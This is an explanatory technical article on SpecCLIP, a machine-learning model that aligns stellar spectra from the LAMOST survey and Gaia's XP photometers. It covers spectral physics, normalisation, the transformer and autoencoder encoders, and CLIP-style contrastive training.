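# SpecCLIP: an AI model that relates stellar spectra from different telescopes

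## What SpecCLIP is and why spectra from different telescopes are hard to combine

SpecCLIP is a neural network that analyses stellar spectra, which are measurements of a star's brightness at each wavelength. The spectra come from LAMOST, a survey telescope at Xinglong in northern China, and Gaia, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite. The two instruments produce very different kinds of spectrum, but SpecCLIP converts both into lists of numbers that a program can compare directly. It uses these lists to estimate properties of the star such as temperature and iron content, predict what the other instrument would have measured, and find other stars with similar spectra.

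Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first described the model in *SpecCLIP*, a preprint from July 2025. The Astrophysical Journal published the paper on 11 February 2026, according to *Chinese Scientists Develop AI Model to Decode Star Data Across Telescopes* (Dou, 2026). Most of the authors work in Beijing, at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the academy's National Astronomical Observatories, or in Hangzhou, at Zhejiang Laboratory, a research institute. Xiaosheng Zhao, one of three authors who share equal credit, also has a post at Johns Hopkins University. Timothy Beers of Notre Dame and Yuan-Sen Ting of Ohio State are co-authors.

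The newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered the model on 25 February 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the story in English, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences republished that text on its site as *Chinese Researchers Develop AI Model to Process Stellar Data from Different Telescopes* (2026). In it, Yang Huang, the paper's corresponding author, calls SpecCLIP a "translator" that puts data from both surveys into a "universal language". The story also mentions searches for very old stars and for planets like Earth. The comparison with translation is fair up to a point, and its limits depend on what a spectrum contains and how much of it each telescope captures.

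### What astronomers read from a spectrum

The hot, dense gas at a star's visible surface gives off light at all wavelengths. The light then passes through thinner, cooler gas, where atoms absorb it at particular wavelengths and leave dark lines in the star's spectrum. Each element has its own set of lines, at wavelengths known from laboratory measurements.

A star's temperature affects the overall shape of its spectrum. The Sun, at about 5,800 kelvin, is brightest near 500 nanometres (nm), in the green. A star at 4,000 kelvin is brightest near 725 nm, at the far red end of the visible range. The shape alone can suggest the wrong temperature, because dust between the star and the observer dims blue light more than red, an effect astronomers call extinction or reddening. A hot star behind dust can have nearly the same colour as a cooler star with no dust in front of it. Spectral lines help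 distinguish the two, because their relative strengths also change with temperature and dust hardly affects them.

Surface gravity, which astronomers express as a logarithm, log g, distinguishes dwarfs from giants. A dwarf such as the Sun has a small radius for its mass and a log g of about 4.4. A red giant with a log g of 2.4 has a hundredth of the Sun's surface gravity. Stronger gravity compresses the atmosphere, so atoms collide more often, which broadens some of the spectral lines.

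Composition comes from how strong the lines are once temperature and gravity have been allowed for. The usual yardstick is iron abundance:

[Fe/H] = log₁₀(N_Fe/N_H) of the star − log₁₀(N_Fe/N_H) of the Sun

where N_Fe and N_H are the numbers of iron and hydrogen atoms. The Sun has [Fe/H] = 0 by definition, a star at −1 has a tenth of the Sun's iron relative to hydrogen, and a star at −3 has a thousandth. Astronomers call one step on this scale, a factor of ten, a dex. Stars below −3 are extremely metal-poor.

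These numbers matter for the history of the Milky Way because the outer layers of a long-lived star mostly keep the composition of the gas from which it formed. The Big Bang made hydrogen, helium and a trace of lithium. Nearly everything heavier came from stars, which returned it to the gas as they died, so a star with very little iron formed from gas that few earlier stars had enriched. Such a star is usually old, although a small galaxy that enriched its gas slowly could keep forming metal-poor stars for a long time.

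A second ratio, [α/Fe], compares elements such as magnesium and silicon with iron. Massive stars explode within millions of years of forming and supply much of the magnesium and silicon. A large share of the iron comes later, from exploding white dwarfs. Where stars formed quickly, many were born before that iron arrived, so they have high [α/Fe]. Astronomers can use the two ratios and the stars' orbits to identify groups that formed at different rates, including stars from small galaxies that the Milky Way has absorbed.

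### Two surveys with different strengths

LAMOST guides the light of many stars at once through optical fibres into its spectrographs. Gaia's blue and red photometers use prisms, without fibres, to spread each star's light as the satellite scans the sky. Astronomers refer to the two photometers together as XP and to LAMOST's low-resolution spectra as LRS, though "low-resolution" is relative, as the table shows.

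| | LAMOST LRS | Gaia XP |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths | about 385–900 nm | about 336–1,021 nm |
| Resolving power (R) | about 1,800 | about 30–100 |
| Smallest difference separable at 517 nm | about 0.3 nm | about 5–17 nm |
| Published spectra | over 10 million (data release 11) | about 220 million (data release 3) |

Resolving power is the wavelength divided by the smallest difference in wavelength that the instrument can separate. LAMOST can separate magnesium's three strong lines between 516.7 and 518.4 nm, which astronomers use to judge both gravity and composition. An XP spectrum blurs all three together, along with the iron lines on either side. Published values for XP's resolving power differ. *The Galactic disk structure revealed by Gaia XP spectra* (2026) gives 15 to 85, and *Constraining the Binary Fraction and Mass-Ratio Distribution of FGK Dwarfs with Gaia* (2026) gives about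 50. On any of these values, LAMOST's detail is at least eighteen times finer.

Gaia's XP spectra are far coarser than LAMOST's low-resolution spectra. The text on the Chinese Academy of Sciences site and the article by Dou both imply the opposite by calling Gaia's spectra "high-precision", a term that suits Gaia's measurements of position and total brightness. The XP spectra also have known calibration errors. *Vera C. Rubin LSST Synthetic Magnitudes derived from Gaia XP Spectra* (2026) lists an error below 400 nm that depends on a star's colour, and others, between 500 and 600 nm and beyond 950 nm, that depend on its brightness. Two identical stars at different distances can therefore have slightly different XP spectra, and a model that doesn't account for these errors could attribute the difference to composition.

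Gaia has published spectra for about twenty times as many objects as LAMOST, most of them brighter than magnitude 17.6. Zhao and colleagues refer in one passage to an XP database of over two billion stars, but that is closer to the size of Gaia's whole catalogue, and the published XP spectra amount to about a tenth of it. According to *XP-TEAL* (2026), Gaia's blue photometer covers roughly 330 to 680 nm and its red one 640 to 1,050 nm. Together they cover the whole visible range and a little on both sides.

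One reason to combine the two surveys is that LAMOST's sharper spectra are better for some measurements and Gaia's broader ones are better for others. Zhao and colleagues tested models trained on only one survey. For iron abundance, the typical error was 0.066 dex with LAMOST and 0.126 dex with Gaia. For reddening by dust, Gaia did better, with an error of 0.036 magnitudes compared with 0.076 for LAMOST. The test stars were different in the two cases, so the ratios are rough, but the pattern makes physical sense. Dust changes the slope of a spectrum over hundreds of nanometres, but SpecCLIP uses only the 400 to 560 nm range of each LAMOST spectrum and divides out its overall shape beforehand.

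The spectra are also stored in different formats. A LAMOST spectrum is a list of brightness values by wavelength. *The Zero Enrichment Rare Objects (ZERO) Survey I* (2026) explains that the Gaia archive stores each XP spectrum as the coefficients of 55 standard mathematical curves for each photometer, so the user has to reconstruct brightness by wavelength from them. Gaia's fourth data release, on 2 December 2026, came too late for SpecCLIP. It includes spectra of nearly 250 million stars, according to *Gaia DR4*, an announcement by the French space agency CNES that doesn't break the total down by instrument.

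### Why older methods do not join the surveys

Astronomers have long used software to estimate stellar properties from spectra. Nearly all of it works by comparison with a reference set, so it is less reliable for kinds of stars that the set lacks.

The official LAMOST pipeline, LASP, compares each spectrum with a library of real stars whose properties are already known. That library, ELODIE, has too few metal-poor stars, so LASP cannot measure iron abundances below [Fe/H] = −2.5. A star at −3.5 has a tenth of the iron of a star at −2.5, yet LASP's catalogue can list nearly the same abundance for both. This is a problem for studying the earliest stars, because every extremely metal-poor star falls below the limit.

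Computed spectra avoid such gaps. A physical model of a stellar atmosphere can produce a synthetic spectrum for any given temperature, gravity and composition, even for a star at −5. But the models simplify the motion of the gas and use incomplete lists of atomic lines, so synthetic spectra differ from observed ones. A program that fits one to the other can then compensate for a fault in the physics by changing the star's estimated composition. Machine learning does not by itself remove the choice between observed and synthetic references. The Cannon, a method from 2015, learns from observed stars with known properties, and the Payne, which followed it, learns from synthetic spectra. Zhao and colleagues point out that all these methods rely heavily on supervision of one kind or the other.

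The number of analysis pipelines also makes surveys hard to combine. Most pipelines deliver temperature, gravity, and the abundances of iron and a few other elements. Reddening, mass and age usually need separate software with its own assumptions, and all of it has to be adapted for each instrument with a different resolution or wavelength range. One survey's pipeline might give a star [Fe/H] = −1.0 while another's gives the same star −1.2. If one survey covers the northern sky and the other the southern, anyone who merges the two catalogues will find a difference in iron abundance between north and south that is caused only by the software.

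SpecCLIP partly overcomes these problems. Its metallicity estimates go below −2.5, but its training stars included metal-poor ones from special catalogues, and no such model could be trusted in that range without reference values there. The authors note that all their reference values ultimately depend on physical modelling. The main version uses a separate small network for each property, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences text says it measures everything "in one go". The authors also tried estimating several properties jointly and found similar performance overall. All the small networks start from the same numerical description of the spectrum.

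### The machine-learning terms

A label is a trusted value of a star's property. If APOGEE, an infrared survey with much higher resolution than LAMOST, has measured [Fe/H] = −0.5 for a star that both have observed, −0.5 can serve as the label for the star's LAMOST spectrum. Labels are scarcer than spectra. Zhao and colleagues selected about 100,000 labelled stars for most properties, but had only a few thousand for those that depend on stellar oscillations.

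This scarcity is the reason for building a foundation model, which learns first from a large body of unlabelled data and then from a few labels for each particular task. Large language models are trained the same way, which is why the press mentioned them, but SpecCLIP does not process text. The second half of its name comes from CLIP, a 2021 method for matching pictures with their captions. SpecCLIP instead matches one spectrum with another.

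An encoder is a network that turns a spectrum into a list of numbers called an embedding. The Gaia encoder turns 343 brightness values into 768 numbers. None of the 768 has an assigned meaning such as "temperature"; the useful information is in the pattern they form together. If embeddings had only three numbers, two stars like the Sun might have (0.90, 0.10, 0.40) and (0.88, 0.12, 0.41), while a red giant might have (0.10, 0.85, −0.50). A program can tell that the first two stars are similar because their numbers are close.

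A decoder does the reverse, turning the 768 numbers into a spectrum, such as the 1,462 brightness values that SpecCLIP uses from a LAMOST observation.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network that computes each number in a layer by taking a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer and applying a nonlinear function. SpecCLIP's MLPs pass the 768 numbers of an embedding through layers of 1,024, 512 and 64 numbers to produce a single number, such as −0.5 for [Fe/H].

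Two measures describe how good such estimates are. Scatter, written σ, is the typical size of the errors: a σ of 0.07 dex in [Fe/H] means that the iron content is typically off by about 17 per cent. R² compares the model with the laziest possible guess, the average of all the stars:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of always guessing the mean)

If three stars have true values of −2, −1 and 0, and a model estimates −1.9, −1.0 and −0.1, its squared errors add up to 0.02. Guessing the mean for every star would give 2, so R² is 0.99. If the last estimate were +2 instead, the sum would rise to 4.01 and R² would fall to about −1, so a single large error can make the model score worse than guessing the mean.

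The same thing happens in the real results. When Zhao and colleagues fed unprocessed LAMOST spectra into an MLP, σ for [Fe/H] was a respectable 0.070, but R² was −0.882. The formula for σ in their tables gives extreme errors little or no weight, and in their plots they discard errors beyond three times σ. A small σ in this work therefore means that the predictions are accurate for most stars, but a few could still be very wrong, so σ and R² should be read together.

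### From spectrum to result

SpecCLIP first puts each survey's spectra on a common scale and trains one encoder for LAMOST and another for Gaia, each on roughly a million unlabeled spectra. It then takes about 820,000 pairs, each a LAMOST and a Gaia spectrum of the same star, and uses contrastive training to fit further layers on top of the encoders, so that the two embeddings of one star are close together and those of different stars are far apart. In the fuller versions of the model, decoders learn at the same time to rebuild each spectrum from its own embedding and to predict the other survey's spectrum from it. Small MLPs then learn from labels to turn embeddings into temperature, iron abundance and other stellar properties. Finding similar stars requires no labels, only a search for the nearest embeddings.

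"Translator" is accurate for the decoders that predict a Gaia spectrum from a LAMOST spectrum, or the reverse. The "universal language" is the shared space of embeddings, which so far covers two surveys. Adding a third telescope would require a new encoder and more training to align it. When translating from Gaia to LAMOST, the model also has to fill in detail that Gaia's prisms blurred away, and it can do so only from what is typical of the stars it was trained on. If a star has an unusual amount of magnesium that leaves no trace in its XP spectrum, the predicted LAMOST spectrum will show the typical amount.

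## Preparing the spectra and training an encoder for each survey

Each SpecCLIP encoder trains on spectra from a single survey, so Zhao and colleagues could choose a different sample, normalisation and network design for LAMOST and for Gaia. Some of these choices remove information that later steps cannot restore.

### Choosing the stars

Zhao and colleagues kept 966,082 of the more than 10 million low-resolution spectra in LAMOST's data release 11. They required a g magnitude below 15.8 and a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 in the g band, a standard blue-green filter. At a ratio of 50, the noise is about 2 per cent of the signal, so a line that removes 10 per cent of the light stands out. Clean spectra suit the training task, in which the network predicts missing parts of a spectrum, because random noise is unpredictable.

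The signal-to-noise cut for the training set excludes faint stars and noisy spectra. Zhao and colleagues later accepted signal-to-noise ratios down to 20 when they collected labelled stars, so the encoder has to process spectra up to two and a half times as noisy as any in its training set.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to balance the kinds of star in the training data. Astronomers sort stars by temperature into lettered types, and most LAMOST stars belong to types A, F, G and K, which run from roughly 10,000 kelvin down to 4,000. The team aimed for similar numbers of these four types and included the others as well. They also wanted a balance of dwarfs and giants, but LAMOST has observed many more dwarfs, and the final sample had 3.8 dwarfs for every giant. Their criteria don't mention iron abundance, and extremely metal-poor stars are rare in any large survey, so these stars probably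 make up a tiny part of the training data.

SpecCLIP uses one million Gaia XP spectra, less than half a per cent of those published. About 80 per cent belong to stars that LAMOST has also observed. This overlap helps match the surveys later, but it means the Gaia encoder's training sample depends largely on LAMOST's choice of targets. LAMOST is in the northern hemisphere, so stars in the far south can only come from the remaining 20 per cent. For both surveys, SpecCLIP uses nine tenths of the sample for training and one tenth to check progress.

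### What normalisation removes

Zhao and colleagues cut each LAMOST spectrum to the range from 400 to 560 nm and resampled it at 1,462 points, evenly spaced in the logarithm of wavelength. Each wavelength is 0.023 per cent longer than the one before, a step of about 0.12 nm near the magnesium lines at 517 nm. LAMOST can separate features about 0.3 nm apart there, so the sampling is fine enough to keep the detail. With logarithmic spacing, a star's motion towards or away from Earth also shifts every line by the same number of points, about one for each 69 km/s, because the motion multiplies every wavelength by the same factor.

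The next step is to divide out the continuum, the smooth level that the spectrum would have without absorption lines. No instrument measures this level directly, so a program has to estimate it:

1. A median filter seven points wide removes noise spikes and the narrowest lines, and a second, lighter filter smooths what remains.
2. The program fits a fifth-order polynomial to the blue part of the spectrum and finds where the curve peaks.
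3. If the peak is below 450 nm, which indicates a hot star, the program interpolates across three hand-picked ranges: 403–416, 427–441 and 480–494 nm. Each contains a hydrogen line, and in hot stars these lines are broad enough to drag the fit down.
4. The program then fits the polynomial ten more times. Each time it uses the fit to fill in the absorption features, so the curve rises towards the tops of the spectrum.

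Suppose the continuum near a magnesium line is 100 units and the brightness at the line's centre is 60, so the normalised value is 0.6. If dust halves the star's light at that wavelength, these become 50 and 30, and the normalised value is still 0.6. Normalisation helps in measuring composition because it largely removes the effects of distance and dust, along with any error in the telescope's sensitivity that varies gradually with wavelength.

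But the division also removes the star's colour. This probably explains LAMOST's larger errors for reddening, and it limits how well SpecCLIP can predict a Gaia spectrum from a LAMOST one. Reddening estimates from the LAMOST encoder still reached a surprisingly high R² of 0.711, perhaps partly because of indirect clues. A network can recognise a giant from its spectral lines, and giants tend to be behind more dust because they are visible at greater distances than dwarfs.

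The estimated continuum can also be wrong. In a cool, iron-rich star, the lines are so crowded that few points reach the true continuum, so the fitted curve is too low and the lines appear shallower than they are. A network can learn to allow for this error as long as all its users normalise spectra in exactly the same way.

The cut to 400–560 nm removes about two thirds of LAMOST's wavelength range, including the red hydrogen line at 656 nm, the sodium pair at 589 nm and three strong calcium lines between 850 and 866 nm. It also excludes a calcium line at 393 nm, just beyond the blue edge. This may be the only metal line clearly visible in a low-resolution spectrum of an extremely metal-poor star, so its absence matters for the search for such stars. *Generalization from Low- to Moderate-Resolution Spectra with Neural Networks* (Zhao, Ting and colleagues, 2026) lists the blue-only range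 among the limitations of the SpecCLIP encoders.

Their follow-up also gives an idea of what the remaining range contains. They applied small networks that work directly on normalised brightness values to metal-poor stars from another survey, DESI, and measured how much the predicted [Fe/H] changed when each value changed slightly. The hydrogen line at 486 nm had the most effect, followed by the magnesium lines near 517 nm and then the iron lines. They think the networks first use hydrogen to fix the temperature and gravity, then magnesium to estimate the general metal content, and finally iron to refine the result. If so, the estimated iron abundance could be off for a metal-poor star with an unusual amount of magnesium.

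Zhao and colleagues treated Gaia's XP spectra differently. Each spectrum has 343 points, one every 2 nm from 336 to about 1,020 nm, and they divided every point by the brightness at 550 nm. A star that is twice as bright at 800 nm as at 550 nm gets a value of 2 at 800 nm, whether it is near or far. This removes the star's overall brightness but keeps its colour, which they reasoned may sometimes distinguish stars better than individual features can in such coarse spectra. They chose 550 nm because it is near the middle of the V band, a standard filter, and gives a stable reference for very different stars.

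Dividing by the value at 550 nm makes the whole spectrum depend on that one point. If that value is 2 per cent too high, all the others come out about 2 per cent too low. Gaia's calibration has a brightness-dependent error between 500 and 600 nm, which the division could spread across the whole spectrum.

### The masked transformer for LAMOST

The LAMOST encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words in a language model but here are short pieces of a spectrum. The encoder learns by filling in pieces hidden during training. Zhao and colleagues adapted the design from a model that Parker and colleagues published in 2024.

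The program rescales each normalised spectrum by subtracting the mean of its 1,462 values from every value and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, if a Sun-like star's spectrum has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a line that reaches down to 0.60 becomes −3. A metal-poor star with very shallow lines might have a standard deviation of only 0.02, and its deepest line could also become −3. To keep the difference between strong and weak lines, which this rescaling would otherwise hide, the program stores the base-10 logarithm of the standard deviation as an extra token. Its value is −1.0 for the Sun-like star and −1.7 for the metal-poor one.

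The program then cuts the spectrum into pieces of 20 points, each overlapping the next by 10 points. This gives 146 tokens, and the token for the standard deviation brings the sequence to 147.

The program then masks part of the sequence by dividing it into six stretches of 24 tokens and setting 10 consecutive tokens to zero at a random position in each. This hides 60 tokens, about 41 per cent of the total. Earlier versions of the paper gave the length of each masked run as 20 tokens, which footnotes have since corrected to 10. Masking 20 would have hidden more than four fifths of the spectrum and made the task far harder.

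Zhao and colleagues chose contiguous chunks because spectral features extend over neighbouring wavelengths. The overlap between tokens is another reason. Nearly every point belongs to two tokens, so if the program hid a single token, its neighbours would still contain all 20 values and the network could copy them. A chunk of 10 tokens covers 110 points, and the visible neighbours contain only the outer 10 on each side, so the other 90 are fully hidden. Those 90 points cover 8 to 12 nm, depending on the wavelength, enough to hide all three magnesium lines near 517 nm at once.

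Suppose that happens to the Sun-like star. An initial layer turns every token, including the hidden ones, into a list of 768 numbers and adds a code for its position, so the network has a record of where the gap is. Six further layers then update the lists through self-attention, which combines information from the whole sequence:

new list for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

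The network computes the vectors q, k and v from each token's current list, using weights learned in training, and d is the number of entries in each of q and k. The number aᵢⱼ determines how much token j contributes to token i. Each layer does this six times in parallel with different weights, then processes each token separately. When token i is in the magnesium gap, a trained network can make aᵢⱼ large for tokens that contain the hydrogen line at 486 nm, which depends strongly on temperature, or visible iron lines, which depend on composition. Together, the hydrogen and iron lines indicate how deep the magnesium lines of an ordinary star should be.

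A last layer turns the lists back into brightness values, and the program compares them with the true ones:

loss = (1/Σₜ mₜ) Σₜ mₜ ‖predicted tokenₜ − true tokenₜ‖²

Here mₜ is 1 for a hidden token and 0 for a visible one. The sum therefore leaves out visible tokens, which the network could predict perfectly by copying. If the true value at the centre of a hidden magnesium line is −3 and the network predicts −2.5, that point adds 0.25 to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over all the spectra, with gaps in random places. To do well, the network has to learn which lines change together from star to star, and much of that pattern comes from temperature, gravity and composition.

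After training, the encoder takes the complete spectrum, with nothing hidden. Averaging its token lists gives one embedding of 768 numbers.

### The autoencoder for Gaia

For Gaia, Zhao and colleagues tried a similar transformer in which each of the 343 points was its own token, but they got better results from an autoencoder, a simpler network without tokens or masking. It takes all 343 values at once, along with the spectrum's mean and standard deviation. Fully connected layers turn these 345 numbers into an embedding of 768 values, and a mirror-image set of layers is trained to rebuild the original spectrum from it.

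Autoencoders usually have a bottleneck, an embedding much smaller than the input, which forces the network to keep only the most important information. SpecCLIP's embedding is more than twice as large as its input, so the network could in principle pass the 345 input numbers through unchanged and learn nothing. Zhao and colleagues call the design an ordinary autoencoder, while *JEPA for astronomy* (2026), a later study that reuses it, calls it "overcomplete", meaning that the embedding is larger than the input.

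The results suggest that the autoencoder learns something, though less than the main comparison implies. When Zhao and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to estimate log g, the error was 0.757 from the XP spectra and 0.206 from the autoencoder's embeddings. They also tried simulation-based inference, which estimates a probability distribution for each property instead of a single value. With one version, the error was 0.202 from the spectra and 0.182 from the embeddings, a much smaller gain. For temperature, another version did better without the encoder, with an error of 137 kelvin from the spectra and 150 from the embeddings. So the XP spectra already held most of this information in a form that simulation-based inference could use, and a large part of the autoencoder's benefit is that it rearranges the spectrum into something an MLP can learn from easily.

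### How the two designs compare

Zhao and colleagues trained a network of each design on each survey. Each of the four networks had about 42.7 million adjustable weights, and within each survey both designs made the same number of passes through the data. MLPs then estimated stellar properties from each network's embeddings. The errors below are averages over five training runs. The last row gives the number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by the training time.

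| | LAMOST, transformer | LAMOST, autoencoder | Gaia, transformer | Gaia, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Fe/H], σ (dex) | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| [Fe/H], R² | 0.939 | 0.905 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Temperature, σ (K) | 147 | 182 | 215 | 199 |
| log g, σ | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| [α/Fe], R² | 0.906 | 0.904 | 0.713 | 0.737 |
| Passes through the data | 128 | 128 | 191 | 191 |
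| GPUs | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Training time | 20 hours | 2 h 20 min | 40 hours | 2 h 30 min |
| GPU-hours | 160 | about 9 | 320 | 10 |

For LAMOST, the transformer had the higher R² on 16 of 17 properties, all except magnesium, though mostly by small margins. For log g, the autoencoder had a lower typical error despite its worse R², which suggests it had more large errors. For Gaia, the autoencoder was better on temperature, iron, [α/Fe], carbon and nitrogen, and the two designs tied on log g. Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so a difference in the third decimal place means little, and a consistent direction across properties is better evidence than the result for any single property.

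Their main explanation is that a transformer may be worth its complexity for a long spectrum of 1,462 points but not for a shorter one of 343. This is plausible, but the transformer processes tokens, and its token sequence is more than twice as long for Gaia. The LAMOST network turns 1,462 points into 146 tokens, while the Gaia network turns 343 points into 343 tokens.

The size of the tokens may matter more. A LAMOST token contains 20 points, enough to show the shape of a spectral line. A Gaia token is a single brightness value, nearly the same as the values on either side because the points are 2 nm apart and the prisms blur the light over 5 to 17 nm. Cutting XP spectra into longer pieces and retraining the transformer would test this. The training tasks also differ, since the transformer fills in gaps while the autoencoder rebuilds the complete spectrum. Comparing the two models therefore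 can't show which of their differences affected the results.

The transformers and autoencoders were the same size, but their training differed. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 64 spectra per GPU, with eight GPUs for the transformers and four for the autoencoders. The transformers therefore adjusted their weights once every 512 spectra and the autoencoders once every 256, so the autoencoders made twice as many adjustments over the same number of passes through the data. The transformers still needed far more computing. For LAMOST, the transformer used 17 times as many GPU-hours as the autoencoder and had a 6 per cent lower error in [Fe/H]. For Gaia, the autoencoder is clearly the better choice because it was more accurate and used about a thirtieth of the computing.

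### Testing the size of the embedding

Zhao and colleagues also trained the Gaia autoencoder with embeddings of 256, 343, 512 and 768 numbers. The errors were 0.128, 0.127, 0.129 and 0.126 dex in [Fe/H], and 0.207, 0.208, 0.197 and 0.206 in log g, respectively. The two larger sizes did slightly better overall, though neither was best at everything. Their advantage was clearest for reddening, with an error of 0.036 magnitudes compared with 0.038 and 0.039 for the smaller sizes. They write that embeddings at least as large as the input do better, but 343, the length of the spectrum, gave about the same results as 256.

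They conclude from this that learning useful features matters more than compression. They also note that a larger embedding adds adjustable weights, which could improve the results by itself. This effect should be small in the autoencoder, where going from 256 to 768 dimensions would add about 1.3 million weights, or 3 per cent, if the other layers stayed the same. But the MLP that estimates the stellar property takes the embedding as its input, so it grows from about 0.8 to 1.35 million weights. Part of the small gain could come from this larger MLP rather than from better features.

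The test also can't show whether compression would help, because none of the four embedding sizes forces the network to compress in any strict sense. The Gaia archive describes each XP spectrum with 110 coefficients, 55 for each of the two photometers, and the 343 brightness values are calculated from those. An embedding of 256 numbers therefore has ample room for everything in the spectrum. The test does show that a size of 768 does no harm, and this size has the practical advantage of making the Gaia embedding the same length as the LAMOST one.

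### Training cost and the released files

Training the two encoders that Zhao and colleagues chose took about 170 GPU-hours, nearly all of them for the LAMOST transformer. That is little compute for a foundation model. In their 2026 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues call the encoders relatively modest in scale and suggest that more complex spectral features may require larger ones.

Other astronomers can skip this training because Zhao and colleagues have published the trained weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning models, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The repository contains three encoders of 43 million weights each: the LAMOST transformer, the Gaia autoencoder and the Gaia transformer that did less well. It also contains three versions of the complete model, with both surveys already aligned, of 100, 126 and 168 million weights. The largest is a download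 of about 1.34 gigabytes. The code and worked examples are on GitHub.

A configuration file on Hugging Face lists the preparation steps for each survey and a sample of about 10 megabytes of paired LAMOST and Gaia spectra for trying out searches. The repository's list of weights doesn't include the small networks that estimate temperature, iron abundance and other properties, so users with only these files need labelled stars to train them. Training these networks takes much less computation than training an encoder. In the 2026 follow-up, retraining a similar network on about 2,000 stars took about 20 seconds on one GPU.

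## Matching the two surveys' spectra star by star

SpecCLIP's two encoders were trained separately, so their embeddings are not comparable at first. For example, the tenth number in a LAMOST embedding is unrelated to the tenth number in a Gaia embedding. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of embeddings from the same star, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and found an average of 0.05.

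The researchers then trained the model to match each star's spectrum from one survey with its spectrum from the other, using 820,568 stars that both surveys have observed. This training needs no labels beyond which spectra belong to the same star. The two instruments have little in common, so most of what the two spectra share comes from the star and the dust in front of it. To recognise pairs, a network therefore has to pick out much the same information that astronomers want.

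Zhao and colleagues trained on about 738,500 pairs, nine tenths of the total, and kept the rest for checks. Most of the pairs probably come from the Gaia encoder's training sample, which overlaps heavily with LAMOST. In their 2026 follow-up, they add that they counted this overlap regardless of signal-to-noise ratio. The pairs may therefore include LAMOST spectra noisier than any the LAMOST encoder had trained on.

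### From captions to stars

The method comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model for images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first tried to train a network to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned slowly because people can describe the same picture in many ways. They switched to the easier task of working out which caption in a batch belongs to which image. This was about four times as efficient as predicting which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They trained CLIP on 400 million pairs from the internet. Its loss function dates from 2016 and became widely known in 2018 as InfoNCE.

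In *AstroCLIP*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2023) extended the method to galaxies, using an image and a spectrum for each of 197,632 galaxies. SpecCLIP's LAMOST encoder also takes its design from this model. The team trained an image encoder and a spectrum encoder separately before aligning them, partly because they had 76 million images but spectra for only a small fraction of those galaxies, and partly because contrastive training from scratch can be unstable and require a lot of computation. SpecCLIP follows the same two steps, although the first reason hardly applies because it has nearly as many pairs as single spectra in either training sample.

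*Deep Multimodal Representation Learning for Stellar Spectra* (Buck and Schwarz, 2024) aligned Gaia's coarse XP spectra with the finer spectra from the satellite's radial velocity spectrometer (RVS), which cover a narrow range in the near infrared. The model was trained without labels, yet estimating each star's temperature from the 13 labelled stars with the closest embeddings gave an R² of 0.987. For [α/Fe], R² was 0.849. Learning to match spectra had evidently arranged the stars by their physical properties. Buck and Schwarz also trained decoders to produce an RVS spectrum from XP data, so SpecCLIP was not the first model to align stellar spectra or translate between them. SpecCLIP does both across two observatories and adds decoders that rebuild each spectrum from its own embedding.

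| | CLIP | AstroCLIP | Buck and Schwarz | SpecCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it matches | images and text | galaxy images and spectra | Gaia XP and Gaia RVS | LAMOST and Gaia XP |
| Pairs | 400 million | 197,632 | 841,300 | 820,568 |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,024 per GPU |
| Scale factor | learned, at most 100 | 15.5 | 100 | 15.5 |
| Numbers in an embedding | varies by version | 512 | 32 | 768 |

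Astronomers still use the method for new problems. For example, *A Multimodal Approach to Star–Galaxy Separation* (2026) aligns spectra with images to help tell stars from galaxies.

### The contrastive loss

SpecCLIP adds a projection network of about 7.1 million parameters to each encoder. For LAMOST, this network replaces the plain average of the encoder's token lists with a weighted one. The weights depend on the spectrum, so pieces with informative lines can count for more. The Gaia encoder already produces a single list, so its projection network is an MLP. Both networks output 768 numbers. Zhao and colleagues kept this length to see what alignment adds without further compression. Buck and Schwarz instead chose 32, the next power of two above the combined count of eight stellar parameters and up to 20 element abundances.

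The program scales every projected embedding to length 1. It then multiplies the Gaia embedding of star i by the LAMOST embedding of star j, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is the similarity sᵢⱼ, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A batch of N stars gives an N × N table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. A batch of 1,024 stars has 1,024 true pairs and 1,047,552 mismatched ones.

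For the Gaia spectrum of star i, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(15.5 sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(15.5 sᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct LAMOST spectrum out of the N in the batch. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0, and the loss grows as the probability falls. The program repeats the calculation in the other direction, starting from each LAMOST spectrum and looking for its Gaia partner, which gives a second loss Lᵢ′. The contrastive loss is the average of them all:

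L_clip = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Lᵢ + Lᵢ′)

Training can reduce this loss by raising the similarity of true pairs or lowering that of mismatched pairs. The loss includes mismatched pairs because, as *JEPA for astronomy* explains, a network trained only to make true pairs agree could give every star the same embedding, which would make all the pairs match perfectly but contain no information.

The factor of 15.5 sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. If the correct spectrum's similarity is 0.1 higher than a competitor's, its probability is exp(1.55), or about 4.7, times the competitor's. With the factor of 100 that Buck and Schwarz used, the same difference gives a ratio of about 22,000, so only the closest competitors matter. Zhao and colleagues call 15.5 the "temperature", but other papers usually divide by the temperature instead of multiplying by it, which would make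 SpecCLIP's temperature about 0.065 and Buck and Schwarz's 0.01. Zhao and colleagues took 15.5 from AstroCLIP, where Parker and colleagues had found that a fixed value worked better than a learned one. They don't report trying other values, but Buck and Schwarz did and found that their results depended on the choice.

### Batch size and look-alike stars

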